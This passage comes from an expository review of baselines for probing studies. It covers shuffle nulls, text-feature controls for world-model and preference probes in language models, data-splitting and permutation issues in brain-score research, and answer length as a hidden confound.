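Something similar probably affects the shortest sequences in Dai and colleagues' study. With three symbols, there are only 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences of length four, so 3,277 training sequences would contain about 40 copies of each on average. Because the activation and the belief both depend only on the symbols so far, nearly every test item at the fourth position has exact copies in the training set. A probe with 243 components could probably memorize a separate belief for each of the 81 sequences, and it would do equally well if those beliefs were random numbers.

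Dai and colleagues noticed that R² behaves differently at this length and attributed it to a lack of variety among the beliefs. Shuffling the training beliefs, as they did, can't reveal the duplicates. The duplicates should disappear quickly as the sequences get longer, because there are about 43 million possible sequences of 16 symbols. Most of their results come from much longer sequences, so duplicates are unlikely to explain them.

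### Small effects above a floor of zero

A small score may not matter much even when it is real. Shuffled correlations cluster more tightly around zero as the dataset grows. The EEG study has 196,162 word-level observations, and with that many items the standard deviation of shuffled correlations is about 0.002. If the observations were independent, a correlation of 0.01 would be more than four standard deviations from zero, yet it would explain only 0.01% of the variance. Even a very weak covariate can produce a significant result in a dataset of that size.

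The individual probes' correlation of 0.183 is much larger, but it still corresponds to only about 3% of the variance in the ranked responses. How impressive this is depends on the noise in the recordings. EEG responses to single words are very noisy, so even a perfect prediction of the underlying brain response could have a low correlation with the measured one. The shuffled score of 0.001 doesn't measure the highest correlation possible with this noise.

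Zero can also be the wrong baseline for a claim. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) trained a small transformer on text subtly influenced by a hidden process. The process had eight states arranged in a ring and could move only between neighboring states. A ridge probe recovered the beliefs of an ideal observer with an R² of 0.49. Jerpelea also trained a comparison model on text from a process that could jump from any state to any other, and probing that model on the same documents gave an R² of 0.41.

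Most of the score seems to come from recognizing the current state in the recent text, which both models can do. Only the difference of 0.08 is evidence that the first model learned the order of the ring. Jerpelea checked this by comparing the models only on the text before the first change of state, where knowing the order can't help, and found their scores indistinguishable.

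## Place, time and preference probes compared with probes on plain text features

Jerpelea's comparison model is a more demanding baseline than zero, and so is Yu and colleagues' lexical control, a probe on the text alone. Similar baselines change the interpretation of some well-known results on places, dates and preferences.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and trained ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same to predict the year of death of 37,539 historical figures. On held-out names, R² for places was 0.88 with the smallest model and 0.91 with the largest, and R² for year of death was 0.79 and 0.84.

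"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tests whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent. It concludes that they learn "rich spatiotemporal representations of the real world" and have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised an objection to their own result. If the model had a separate feature for each country but no information about where the countries are, a probe could still learn the right latitude for each country from its training labels. It would then put every place at the center of its country, using a map that was in the probe rather than the model.

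Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by holding out one country at a time. For each place, the error is the share of places whose predictions land closer to its true location than its own prediction does, so random guessing gives 0.5. With the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe was trained on no places from the country. The probe tended to put held-out countries in the right direction but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, and concede that features for other regions could explain it. For example, a feature for Scandinavia would help a probe place Norway after training on Sweden and Denmark.

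### The same names without a language model

Static word vectors, such as the GloVe vectors in the EEG study, are based on which other words tend to appear near each word. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained ridge probes on the averages, using the same entities and train-test split as Gurnee and Tegmark. Garg used even less information on the same datasets, training probes on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name.

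| Input to the probe | R² for coordinates | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText word vectors | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Spelling of the name | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.84 |

(The word-vector rows leave out names with no known words, which make up 8% to 15% of the places.)

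Probes on spelling do at least as well as probes on word vectors, probably because spelling often reveals the language of a name. About a quarter of the place names also included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

For locations within New York City, Garg found that a probe on spelling features reaches an R² of 0.33, while the published Llama-2 scores range from 0.22 to 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities, because their largest model had its biggest relative lead on this dataset. But the larger models may just be better at using borough names and street numbers.

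The word vectors carry geography indirectly. Barenholtz found that the vectors of eastern places are more similar to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors of western places to those of words such as "purdue", an American university. No small group of words seems to be essential. Removing the directions spanned by country names reduced the R² for latitude by only 0.095, from 0.47, while doing the same with similar sets of random words reduced it by 0.032. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which coordinates can be decoded because of a symmetry in how often words occur together, and finds the predicted geometry in both word vectors and transformers. The geometry withstands large changes to the word statistics because many words contribute to it.

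### An oracle that knows only the country

Llama-2 still beats the word vectors by about 0.3 in R². To find out what this advantage consists of, Barenholtz built an oracle, an idealized predictor that is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 model. An oracle given only the century of a person's death reaches 1.00 after rounding.

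R² is therefore almost the same for a detailed map as for a list of countries. Once a probe has every country in the right place, ordering the places perfectly within each country could raise R² by only about 0.04.

The within-group correlation measures that ordering directly. It subtracts each country's average from both the true values and the predictions, then correlates what remains. A probe that puts every French town at the center of France gets no credit. These are the results for latitude:

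| Input | R² | Correlation within continents | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Country oracle | 0.96 | 0.92 | Undefined |

The language models are much better at ordering places within a continent, but the oracle shows that knowing the country is enough to do this. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions are so noisy that replacing each one with the average prediction for its country raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93. For year of death, the correlation within centuries is 0.12 for Llama-2 and 0.05 for GloVe.

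Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage is coarse sorting into the right country or century. That is a fair description of the R² scores, but another result suggests that Llama-2's activations contain more detail than the probe uses. Barenholtz subtracted everything that country membership could linearly predict from the activations, then trained a new probe on the remainder. R² fell to 0.01 or less, as we would expect, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. An ordinary probe is trained to minimize total error, which comes mostly from differences between countries, so it probably underuses the finer information.

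Some of that information is also in the word vectors. When Barenholtz also removed the word vectors' remaining contribution, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. So a linear map from averaged word vectors can't reproduce most of Llama-2's ordering within countries.

### Separate vectors for places with the same name

One weakness of averaged word vectors is that "Paris" has the same vector whether the name refers to the city in France or the one in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tested vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia entity its own vector. These vectors are still static, but each name has already been matched to a specific entity.

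| Input | R², latitude / longitude | Median error in km | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

On year of death, the difference between the entity vectors and Llama-2 is too small to be reliable. On coordinates, the entity vectors match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large, which a study that reported only R² would miss. R² is based on squared errors, so Pythia must be closer on most places but badly wrong on more of the others.

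The entity vectors also have two unfair advantages. Each vector is already matched to a specific entity, which a language model has to infer from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place dataset. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed word associations can produce most of the published accuracy once it is clear what a name refers to.

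### Holding out whole continents

A random split tests a probe only on new places from countries already in its training data. Barenholtz also held out each of five continents in turn and pooled the predictions. Llama-2's R² dropped from 0.89 on both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. GloVe's dropped to −0.52 and −0.89.

These scores look worse than they are because, as with the EEG vigilance scores, always guessing the training average also scores well below zero. A rough estimate, based on typical coordinates for each continent and the number of places in each, puts the score for that guess at about −0.35 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2 scores slightly better than this, and GloVe scores worse.

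The test is also very hard. With the Americas held out, the median longitude error exceeds 140 degrees for every representation. Even a model with an accurate internal map might fail, since the probe has to learn from the other continents how to convert positions on that map into degrees.

Holding out periods of history gave the language models a clearer lead. With each of five blocks of death years held out in turn, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. The entity vectors had matched Llama-2 on the random split, so this is some evidence that Llama-2 represents time differently, though five blocks are too few to make it strong evidence.

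### What a shuffle would add

Neither study reports a baseline from shuffled coordinates or dates. Gurnee and Tegmark compare their proximity error with the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Barenholtz uses one shuffle, to check a different result. Llama-2's scores drop sharply when the part of its activations predictable from word vectors is removed. When Barenholtz repeated the removal with the word vectors assigned to the wrong entities, the scores hardly changed, so the original drop depended on the correct pairing.

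With about 27,000 training places, the formula for refitted probes gives missing shuffle baselines of about −0.01 for GloVe's 300 features and −0.18 for Llama-2-7B's 4,096. A ridge penalty would bring both closer to zero. GloVe's score of 0.50 and Llama-2's 0.88 are both far above these baselines, so a shuffle couldn't show whether Llama-2 encodes anything beyond word associations.

A more informative baseline would shuffle whole countries, giving all the places in France locations in Brazil, all the places in Brazil locations in Japan, and so on. A refitted probe that recognizes French names would put new French towns in Brazil, and its score would stay well above zero. That score would show how much of the 0.88 a probe could achieve with country features alone, the possibility that worried Gurnee and Tegmark. If probes scored much higher on the real arrangement of countries than on the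 shuffled ones, the activations would have to reflect where countries are relative to each other.

### What remains of the world-model claim

Llama-2's advantage supports the claim that it represents locations more precisely than word vectors do. The extra precision comes from the model's layers processing the name. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input vectors over the tokens of each name, R² was only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static word vectors.

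Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding and generalization to new names can't establish that language models have a world model, without claiming that they lack one. The criticism seems right, but it applies to the inference to a world model and not to the decoding results. The word statistics do contain a map, though a coarse one, and a language model could well have built a better one from them.

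Barenholtz also cautions that the comparison does not cover causal evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark provide some from a single neuron in Llama-2-7B that tracks release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book. The test used only three prompts, but scores from static word vectors cannot explain its result.

### Probes for the tasks a model prefers

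Text baselines are just as important when the target comes from the model's own behavior. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026), a research post on LessWrong, Oscar Gilg showed Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and let it choose which to complete. Gilg used these choices to estimate a utility $\mu$ for each of 10,000 tasks. The estimates assume that the model chooses task A over task B with probability $\Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ridge probe predicted each task's utility from the activation for that task's prompt alone.

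On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the utilities. But Gemma likes math problems and avoids harmful requests, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the type of task. Gilg therefore held out whole topics and compared three inputs:

| Input to the probe | Correlation on held-out topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, after instruction training | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B, before instruction training | 0.63 |
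| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a sentence-embedding model | 0.35 |

The post concludes that the task's meaning explains some of the preference signal but not most. A commenter objected that the sentence-embedding model has only 22 million parameters and "doesn't feel like a fair baseline". Gemma is more than a thousand times larger, so its activations should describe a task better whether or not they also encode a preference. The commenter suggested the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Gilg agreed, ran it, and reported that it gets "almost all the way" to Gemma's performance before instruction training. A better description of the text therefore seems to close around half of the original gap. A shuffle would not have revealed the problem, since even the small model's 0.35 is far above zero.

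The commenter also proposed training a probe on one model's activations to predict another model's preferences. If each model's activations predicted its own preferences best, a good description of the task would not be enough to explain the probe's success. Gilg replied that the result would be hard to interpret because models have similar preferences, so even a mismatched probe would score well.

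The follow-up paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), uses the larger embedding model throughout. The Gemma probe's correlations are 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on held-out topics. The probe beats the embedding model on both, by a wider margin on the held-out topics.

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probe's score changes when the task stays the same but the model's preferences change. They paired harmful tasks with benign ones and subtracted the benign score from the harmful one. The average difference was −4.52 by default and +1.15 when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. For a probe on the embedding model, given the same conversations, the average difference rose from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

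This reversal is better evidence than a gap in correlations, but it appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of a reply that the researchers had supplied. At the end of the user's message, the embedding probe separated harmful from benign tasks better than Gemma's probe did. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding probe may capture some evaluation, because they trained it on the same utilities.

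As with the place probes, an intervention provides evidence that a text baseline can't. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other shifted Gemma's chance of choosing the first task to between about 1% and about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the intervention. Random directions had no effect. The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe's correlation on new tasks was higher for that model, at 0.94.

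## Predicting brain activity from language-model activations

Some studies compare language models with the brain by recording people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text. A language model processes the same text, and a regression probe predicts the recordings from the model's activations. The probe's score on held-out text is called the model's brain score. Simple text features can also predict brain activity, which complicates these comparisons.

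The best-known claims about brain scores come from Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*. They compared 43 models on three datasets:

- fMRI scans of people reading short passages one sentence at a time. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels.
- ECoG recordings, from electrodes placed directly on the brain, of patients reading sentences one word at a time.
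- fMRI scans of people listening to stories.

For each voxel, electrode or brain region, they fitted a linear probe and correlated its predictions with the held-out recordings. They then divided the correlation by a noise ceiling, which estimates the highest correlation any predictor could reach with data this noisy. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached close to 100% of the ceiling on the passages and the ECoG data, and 32% on the stories. The ceiling for the passages was only 0.32, so predictions that reach it explain about 10% of the variance in the measured responses.

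Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also optimized for prediction. A version of GPT2-XL with random weights still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, which suggested that the model's architecture alone makes it somewhat brain-like.

They also ran a control in which every word had a fixed random vector with as many dimensions as GPT2-XL's activations. It scored below 15% on average, so a large number of features isn't enough to get a high score. But each word's vector was the same wherever the word occurred, so this control couldn't show whether information about a sentence's position in a passage raised the models' scores.

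### Splitting sentences at random

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, focusing on the passages, which come from two experiments with 384 and 243 sentences. Earlier studies had split these sentences at random between training and test sets, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set.

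This is a problem because brain activity is autocorrelated, meaning that measurements close together in time are similar. Some of this similarity is unrelated to the text. A probe can therefore predict the response to the second sentence by grouping it with the first and third.

To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that encodes only closeness in time. They gave each sentence a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, then spread the 1 across the positions of the other sentences in the passage. In a three-sentence passage, the vectors might become (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with zeros in the positions for all other passages. A probe trained on the first and third sentences will predict brain activity for the second that falls between theirs, without any information about the words.

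With random splits, this model beat GPT2-XL in both experiments. To find out how much of the explained variance the two had in common, the researchers also fitted a probe on both sets of features and calculated

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{time}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}.$$

For example, suppose GPT2-XL explains 10% of the variance, the time model 12%, and both together 14%. GPT2-XL then adds 2 percentage points to the time model, so the time model accounts for 80% of what GPT2-XL explains. The actual figures were 81.5% in the first experiment, 62.7% in the second, and 56.8% in the ECoG data. In the story data, the time model's $R^2$ was about 100 times GPT2-XL's.

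Sentences in the same passage share a topic, so the time model can predict some brain activity that really does depend on the text. Random splits can't separate that activity from the artifact, so these figures don't show that 81.5% of the original result was an artifact.

As with duplicate questions, shuffling whole passages and refitting the probe would have revealed the problem, but shuffling individual responses would have hidden it.

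### Holding out whole passages

A contiguous split solves this problem by keeping each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The time model then necessarily scores zero, because the probe has no training data for the positions in a test passage. GPT2-XL's score also falls but stays above zero.

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reports that the score on the same dataset dropped from about 0.35 when the researchers split by sentence to 0.10 when they split by passage. The researchers point out that new passages may also be harder because they cover new topics. Feghhi and colleagues reduced this difficulty by keeping other passages from the same topic category in the training set.

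The type of split also changes which layers look best. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with random splits, while its middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second, so a researcher who used random splits to find the most brain-like layer would probably have chosen one of the least predictive. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* notes that many earlier studies found the best layers near the middle, which is more consistent with the contiguous result.

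In the ECoG data, the two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.622. ECoG signals change much faster than blood oxygen, so they probably have less autocorrelation for a probe to exploit.

### How an untrained network encodes length and position

Even with contiguous splits, untrained GPT2-XL predicted some brain activity. Feghhi and colleagues traced this to two features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage. A probe on these two features alone did better than any probe that included the untrained network. The two features accounted for 98.4% of the variance that the network explained in the first experiment and all of it in the second.

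Each sentence has many token vectors but only one brain response, so the researchers added the vectors together. This is why a network with random weights can encode the length of a sentence.

Inside each layer, GPT2-XL applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, their average is 0, but the average output is about 0.28. As a result, all tokens end up with a common component $m$ in their vectors. If $d_i$ is the rest of token $i$'s vector, the sum over a sentence with $n$ tokens is

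$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m + d_i) = n\,m + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i .$$

The first term is twice as large for 20 tokens as for 10. The $d_i$ partly cancel, so their sum grows only about as fast as the square root of $n$. A linear probe can therefore recover the length from the component along $m$. Averaging the tokens instead of adding them would remove this cue, because $m$ would then appear once regardless of length.

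The activations also reflect position, because GPT-2 models add a vector to each token that depends only on where the token comes in the text. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but they are the same for every text. The third sentences of two passages occupy many of the same token positions, so the sums over their tokens include many of the same vectors.

The argument about adding tokens doesn't directly explain the original 51%, because Schrimpf and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence. That token still carries a position vector. Its activation also mixes in earlier tokens from the passage, so with random splits, closeness in time could probably also help the untrained network's predictions.

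### What the trained model adds

Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of the trained model's score simple features could cover. They started with length and position and added more complex features one at a time:

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
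| + vectors for sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

(Word senses distinguish, for example, a computer mouse from the animal.) These are shares of small amounts, since GPT2-XL's own $R^2$ was 0.032 in the first experiment and 0.037 in the second.

The static word vectors shouldn't count as a confound in the same way as sentence length. If they predict a response to the meanings of words, that is still a response to language. The table shows, however, that most of GPT2-XL's score on these passages doesn't depend on representing words in context, which is the main difference between it and older models.

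The small $R^2$ values are harder to interpret because the researchers replaced negative values with zero before averaging over voxels. If a probe has no signal, chance will still make some voxels slightly positive, and without negative values to balance them, the average will be above zero. A shuffle that preserves the order within passages could be used to estimate this positive floor.

### Replies and later tests

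Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, called the criticism of random splits "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field, when many groups had always used contiguous splits or separate test stories. Nastase also argued that the three datasets are small and unusual, and that the link between brain scores and next-word prediction had held up in much larger ones, including fMRI scans of 100 people. The review also questioned the treatment of negative values.

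*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) expands the reanalysis and covers 45 models. The researchers replaced negative values only after averaging over each participant's voxels. With contiguous splits, the correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction was no longer significant in any of the three datasets once they excluded static word vectors. Models that process text only from left to right, such as GPT2-XL, had no consistent advantage over those that process it in both directions.

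The simple features again did well. For the passages, position, word rate (the number of words per measurement) and static word vectors accounted for more than 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In every dataset, position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of the variance that the untrained model explained.

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets. They reviewed 28 studies that used other data, and only one had split the data at random. This supports Nastase's point that the problem isn't widespread, though it can occur with other datasets. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for this kind of research, tested two larger fMRI datasets in which people listened to stories. Random splits gave much higher scores than contiguous ones, and removing the measurements next to the boundary between training and test data lowered the scores further.

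In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) returned to the 243-sentence experiment and drew a more favorable conclusion. Removing position information from the models lowered brain scores by up to 0.4, and models trained on protein sequences instead of text did not match brain activity. The protein result suggests that architecture alone isn't enough to produce a match. But removing position information would also lower the scores if they came largely from sentence position. Parra doesn't say whether the five splits kept passages whole, so the scores are hard to compare with those from contiguous splits.

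More recent work has applied some of these lessons. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) keeps sentences from the same context together in most of its tests. It also averages over all layers instead of choosing the best one.

### Why a free shuffle gives too narrow a null

Contiguous splits prevent leakage between training and test data, but researchers still need a baseline to judge whether a score is significant. An ordinary permutation test assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that any order would have been equally likely if activations and targets were unrelated. Measurements taken over time are not exchangeable. A brain recording changes gradually, and shuffling it removes that smoothness, so the real order differs noticeably from shuffled ones even when the recording is unrelated to the text.

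Two smooth, unrelated series can easily drift in the same direction for a while, which produces large correlations by chance. Suppose neighboring values have a correlation of $a$ in the first series and $b$ in the second, and that these correlations fade geometrically over longer gaps. For $n$ measurements, the variance of the correlation between the two series is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}.$$

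With 1,000 measurements and $a = b = 0.9$, the standard deviation is about 0.098. Shuffling one series removes its autocorrelation and reduces the standard deviation to 0.032. Any correlation above 0.052 would then appear significant at the 0.05 level when compared with the shuffled scores, but unrelated series would exceed this threshold about 30% of the time.

One simple remedy is to shuffle the data in blocks, which preserves the order within each block. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025), which follows brain scores over a model's training, keeps the probe's predictions fixed and shuffles the measured responses in blocks of ten scans. The blocks have to be long compared with the autocorrelation, or most of the smoothness is lost where the blocks meet.

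### Shifting, scrambling and misaligning

Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, compare four ways to build a null for time-ordered data. They used EEG recordings of 121 people listening to a story of almost 15 minutes. Their probe reconstructs a property of the speech from the EEG, which is the opposite direction from a brain score. One such property is the envelope, which tracks the speech's loudness over time.

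All four methods are mismatched-target baselines and differ only in how they replace the true speech signal:

| Method | What it does | What it holds fixed | Result for five-second windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffling | Puts the values in random order | The values only | Far too narrow |
| Circular shifting | Moves the signal along and wraps the end around to the start | The values, their order (except at the join) and the spectrum | Broad, with a bump at high correlations |
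| Phase scrambling | Splits the signal into waves and gives each a random starting point | The strength of each wave | Broad and smooth |
| Misalignment | Uses real speech from another part of the recording | The natural structure of speech | A single peak around zero |

The spectrum describes how much of a signal consists of slow and fast changes. Phase scrambling preserves the strength of these changes but destroys features that depend on their timing, such as the sudden onset of a sound.

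The bump for circular shifts comes from small shifts. The envelope stays autocorrelated for about 2.5 seconds in either direction, so a half-second shift leaves much of the true match in place. A window would have to last at least 4.25 minutes to allow 100 independent shifts. The average correlation for circular shifts also wasn't zero. If every shift within a window were equally likely, the average would be exactly zero, as in the four-item example, so the nonzero average probably comes from how the researchers drew the shifts.

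Geirnaert and colleagues recommend misalignment. It tests whether the brain response matches the speech the person heard better than it matches other real speech, which is usually what researchers want to know. The other methods compare against a signal with no structure in time, or against altered versions of the same signal. Misalignment assumes that the recording has similar properties throughout, and it needs enough data to supply unrelated segments. On a long recording, a circular shift with a large minimum distance should give similar results, since it also pairs most of the signal with real speech from another time.

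When a brain measurement changes slowly, mismatched segments need to be further in time from the true ones. Geirnaert and colleagues mention that even misaligned segments can produce spurious correlations in fNIRS, and the same caution should apply to fMRI, which also measures blood oxygen.

The choice of null can also change which features look important. When the researchers filtered the envelope to 1–1.1 Hz, it had one of the highest raw correlations of the eight speech features they tested, although it carries almost no information about the speech. Such a regular signal is easy to match by chance, and comparing it with its own null corrects for this.

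### Nine kinds of control in one study

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* shows how far such controls can go. It uses eight language models to predict brain activity in three datasets, with contiguous blocks for testing. Besides simple features of the text and speech, the controls include:

- random features with the same number of dimensions, and others that also match the autocorrelation of the real ones
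- circular shifts, and shuffled blocks within a story
- activations from texts with shuffled words, reversed context, or context that restarts with every sentence
- activations with the layer labels swapped

The study evaluated 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and language property. In 67 of them, the real activations met the study's criterion for beating the controls. But when it averaged the results for each participant and compared them with the strongest control, the real activations did worse in all three datasets, by 0.044 to 0.067 in correlation.

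That comparison is stricter than it looks, because the best of nine independent noisy scores would average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Real activations that were just as good as the controls would therefore still score below the best control on average.

Comparing the real activations with one kind of control at a time avoids this problem. The real activations were still no better on average than random features, with or without matched autocorrelation, and they beat circular shifts by only 0.0023.

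The raw scores suggest, more simply, that there was little to explain. Only 5,541 of 11,232 raw correlations (49%) were above zero, although the paper describes positive predictions as widespread. We would expect about the same share from predictions unrelated to the brain activity.

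## Answer length, style and task format as hidden predictors

Answer length can help a probe on a model's own answers, much as sentence length helped an untrained network predict brain activity. This can happen even when the probe uses only the activation at the last prompt token, because that activation already contains a fairly good estimate of the answer's length.

### Predicting length before the answer begins

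Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks on prompt activations to predict several properties of the coming answer, including its length and whether it would be correct. In instruction-tuned models, the predicted lengths correlated strongly with the real ones. The correctness probes also did better than guessing, but the paper doesn't test whether they were partly detecting length. The data also included activations from partway through answers, so some of the accuracy may come from text the model had already written.

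Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025), in *When Will the Tokens End?*, predicted how many tokens remained at each point in an answer. Their main method was off by 9 to 25 tokens on average, depending on the model. Most answers from the model with the largest error had no more than 150 tokens. They don't report the error of a constant guess, so it is hard to tell how good these predictions are.

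Merzouk and colleagues do report it. At the last prompt token, their linear probe beat the best constant guess for every model and dataset they tested. On natural-language questions, its error was between 0.57 and 0.88 of the constant guess's error. These are the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens:

| Dataset | Constant guess | Probe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 204.2 | 117.2 | 0.57 |
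| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 212.2 | 141.7 | 0.67 |
| MATH (competition math) | 166.3 | 115.3 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 58.7 | 42.3 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9 | 44.2 | 0.76 |

(The study left out answers that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, which was about a third of the OpenThoughts answers.)

If the errors are roughly normal, ratios of 0.57 and 0.88 correspond to correlations of about 0.8 and 0.5 between predicted and actual length. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because sampling makes answer length partly random. Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each GSM8K question and found that their lengths differed from the question's typical length by 30 to 35 tokens on average. No predictor that uses only the prompt can do better than that, so the probe's error of 42.3 tokens is about 7 to 12 tokens above the limit. A ridge regression on the length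 and words of the prompt, with no activations, had an error of 50.5 tokens and achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

Length is also predictable in models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe on the question to predict the number of reasoning tokens, with a correlation of 0.84.

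Many targets that interest researchers are related to length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and length alone is often as good a detector as more sophisticated methods. A probe on the prompt could therefore predict hallucinations by predicting answer length, if the part of the length that it can predict is the part related to hallucination.

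### How a shuffle counts length as signal

Suppose a probe predicts experts' ratings of 200 held-out answers, and its predictions correlate with the actual ratings at 0.55. The predictions also correlate with answer length at 0.8, and length correlates with the ratings at 0.6. If length were the only link between predictions and ratings, we would expect a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so most of the 0.55 could come from length.

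Shuffling the ratings doesn't reveal this, because it also removes their correlation with length, so length contributes 0.8 × 0 = 0 to the shuffled baseline. That baseline is zero, and the real score is almost eight standard deviations above it. A researcher who used only this baseline would count all of the 0.55 as evidence that the model represents quality.

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely the predictions and ratings are related once we account for length. We fit one regression that predicts the probe's output from length and another that predicts the ratings from length, then correlate the errors of the two regressions. If $p$ stands for the predictions, $y$ for the ratings and $\ell$ for length, the result is

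$$r_{py\cdot\ell} = \frac{r_{py} - r_{p\ell}\,r_{y\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{p\ell}^2)(1-r_{y\ell}^2)}} = \frac{0.55 - 0.48}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64}} = \frac{0.07}{0.48} \approx 0.15.$$

(The denominator is also 0.48, but only by coincidence.)

With 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.28, so there is only weak evidence that the probe detects anything besides length. Length alone explains 36% of the variance in ratings, and adding the probe's predictions raises this to 37.4%.

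Even the remaining 0.15 could come from length, because the researcher measured only one answer per question. Another sample would have had a different length, and the activation at the end of the prompt can reflect only the typical length for the question. If the ratings also depend on typical length, perhaps because the model writes more about topics it knows well, the measured length is a noisy measure of the real covariate, and adjusting for it removes only part of the effect.

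In this example, length could explain the full correlation of 0.55 if just 13% of the variance in measured length were random variation between samples. The correlation due to typical length would then be 0.48/0.87, or 0.55. That much noise is realistic, because roughly a quarter to a third of the variance in length on GSM8K is random if we treat the average deviations as standard deviations.

More data makes this problem worse, because a large sample makes even a small leftover effect statistically significant. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found that false-positive rates were highest with large samples and moderately reliable measurements, and approached 100% in some cases. For answer length, the simplest remedy is to sample several answers to each question and adjust for their average length.

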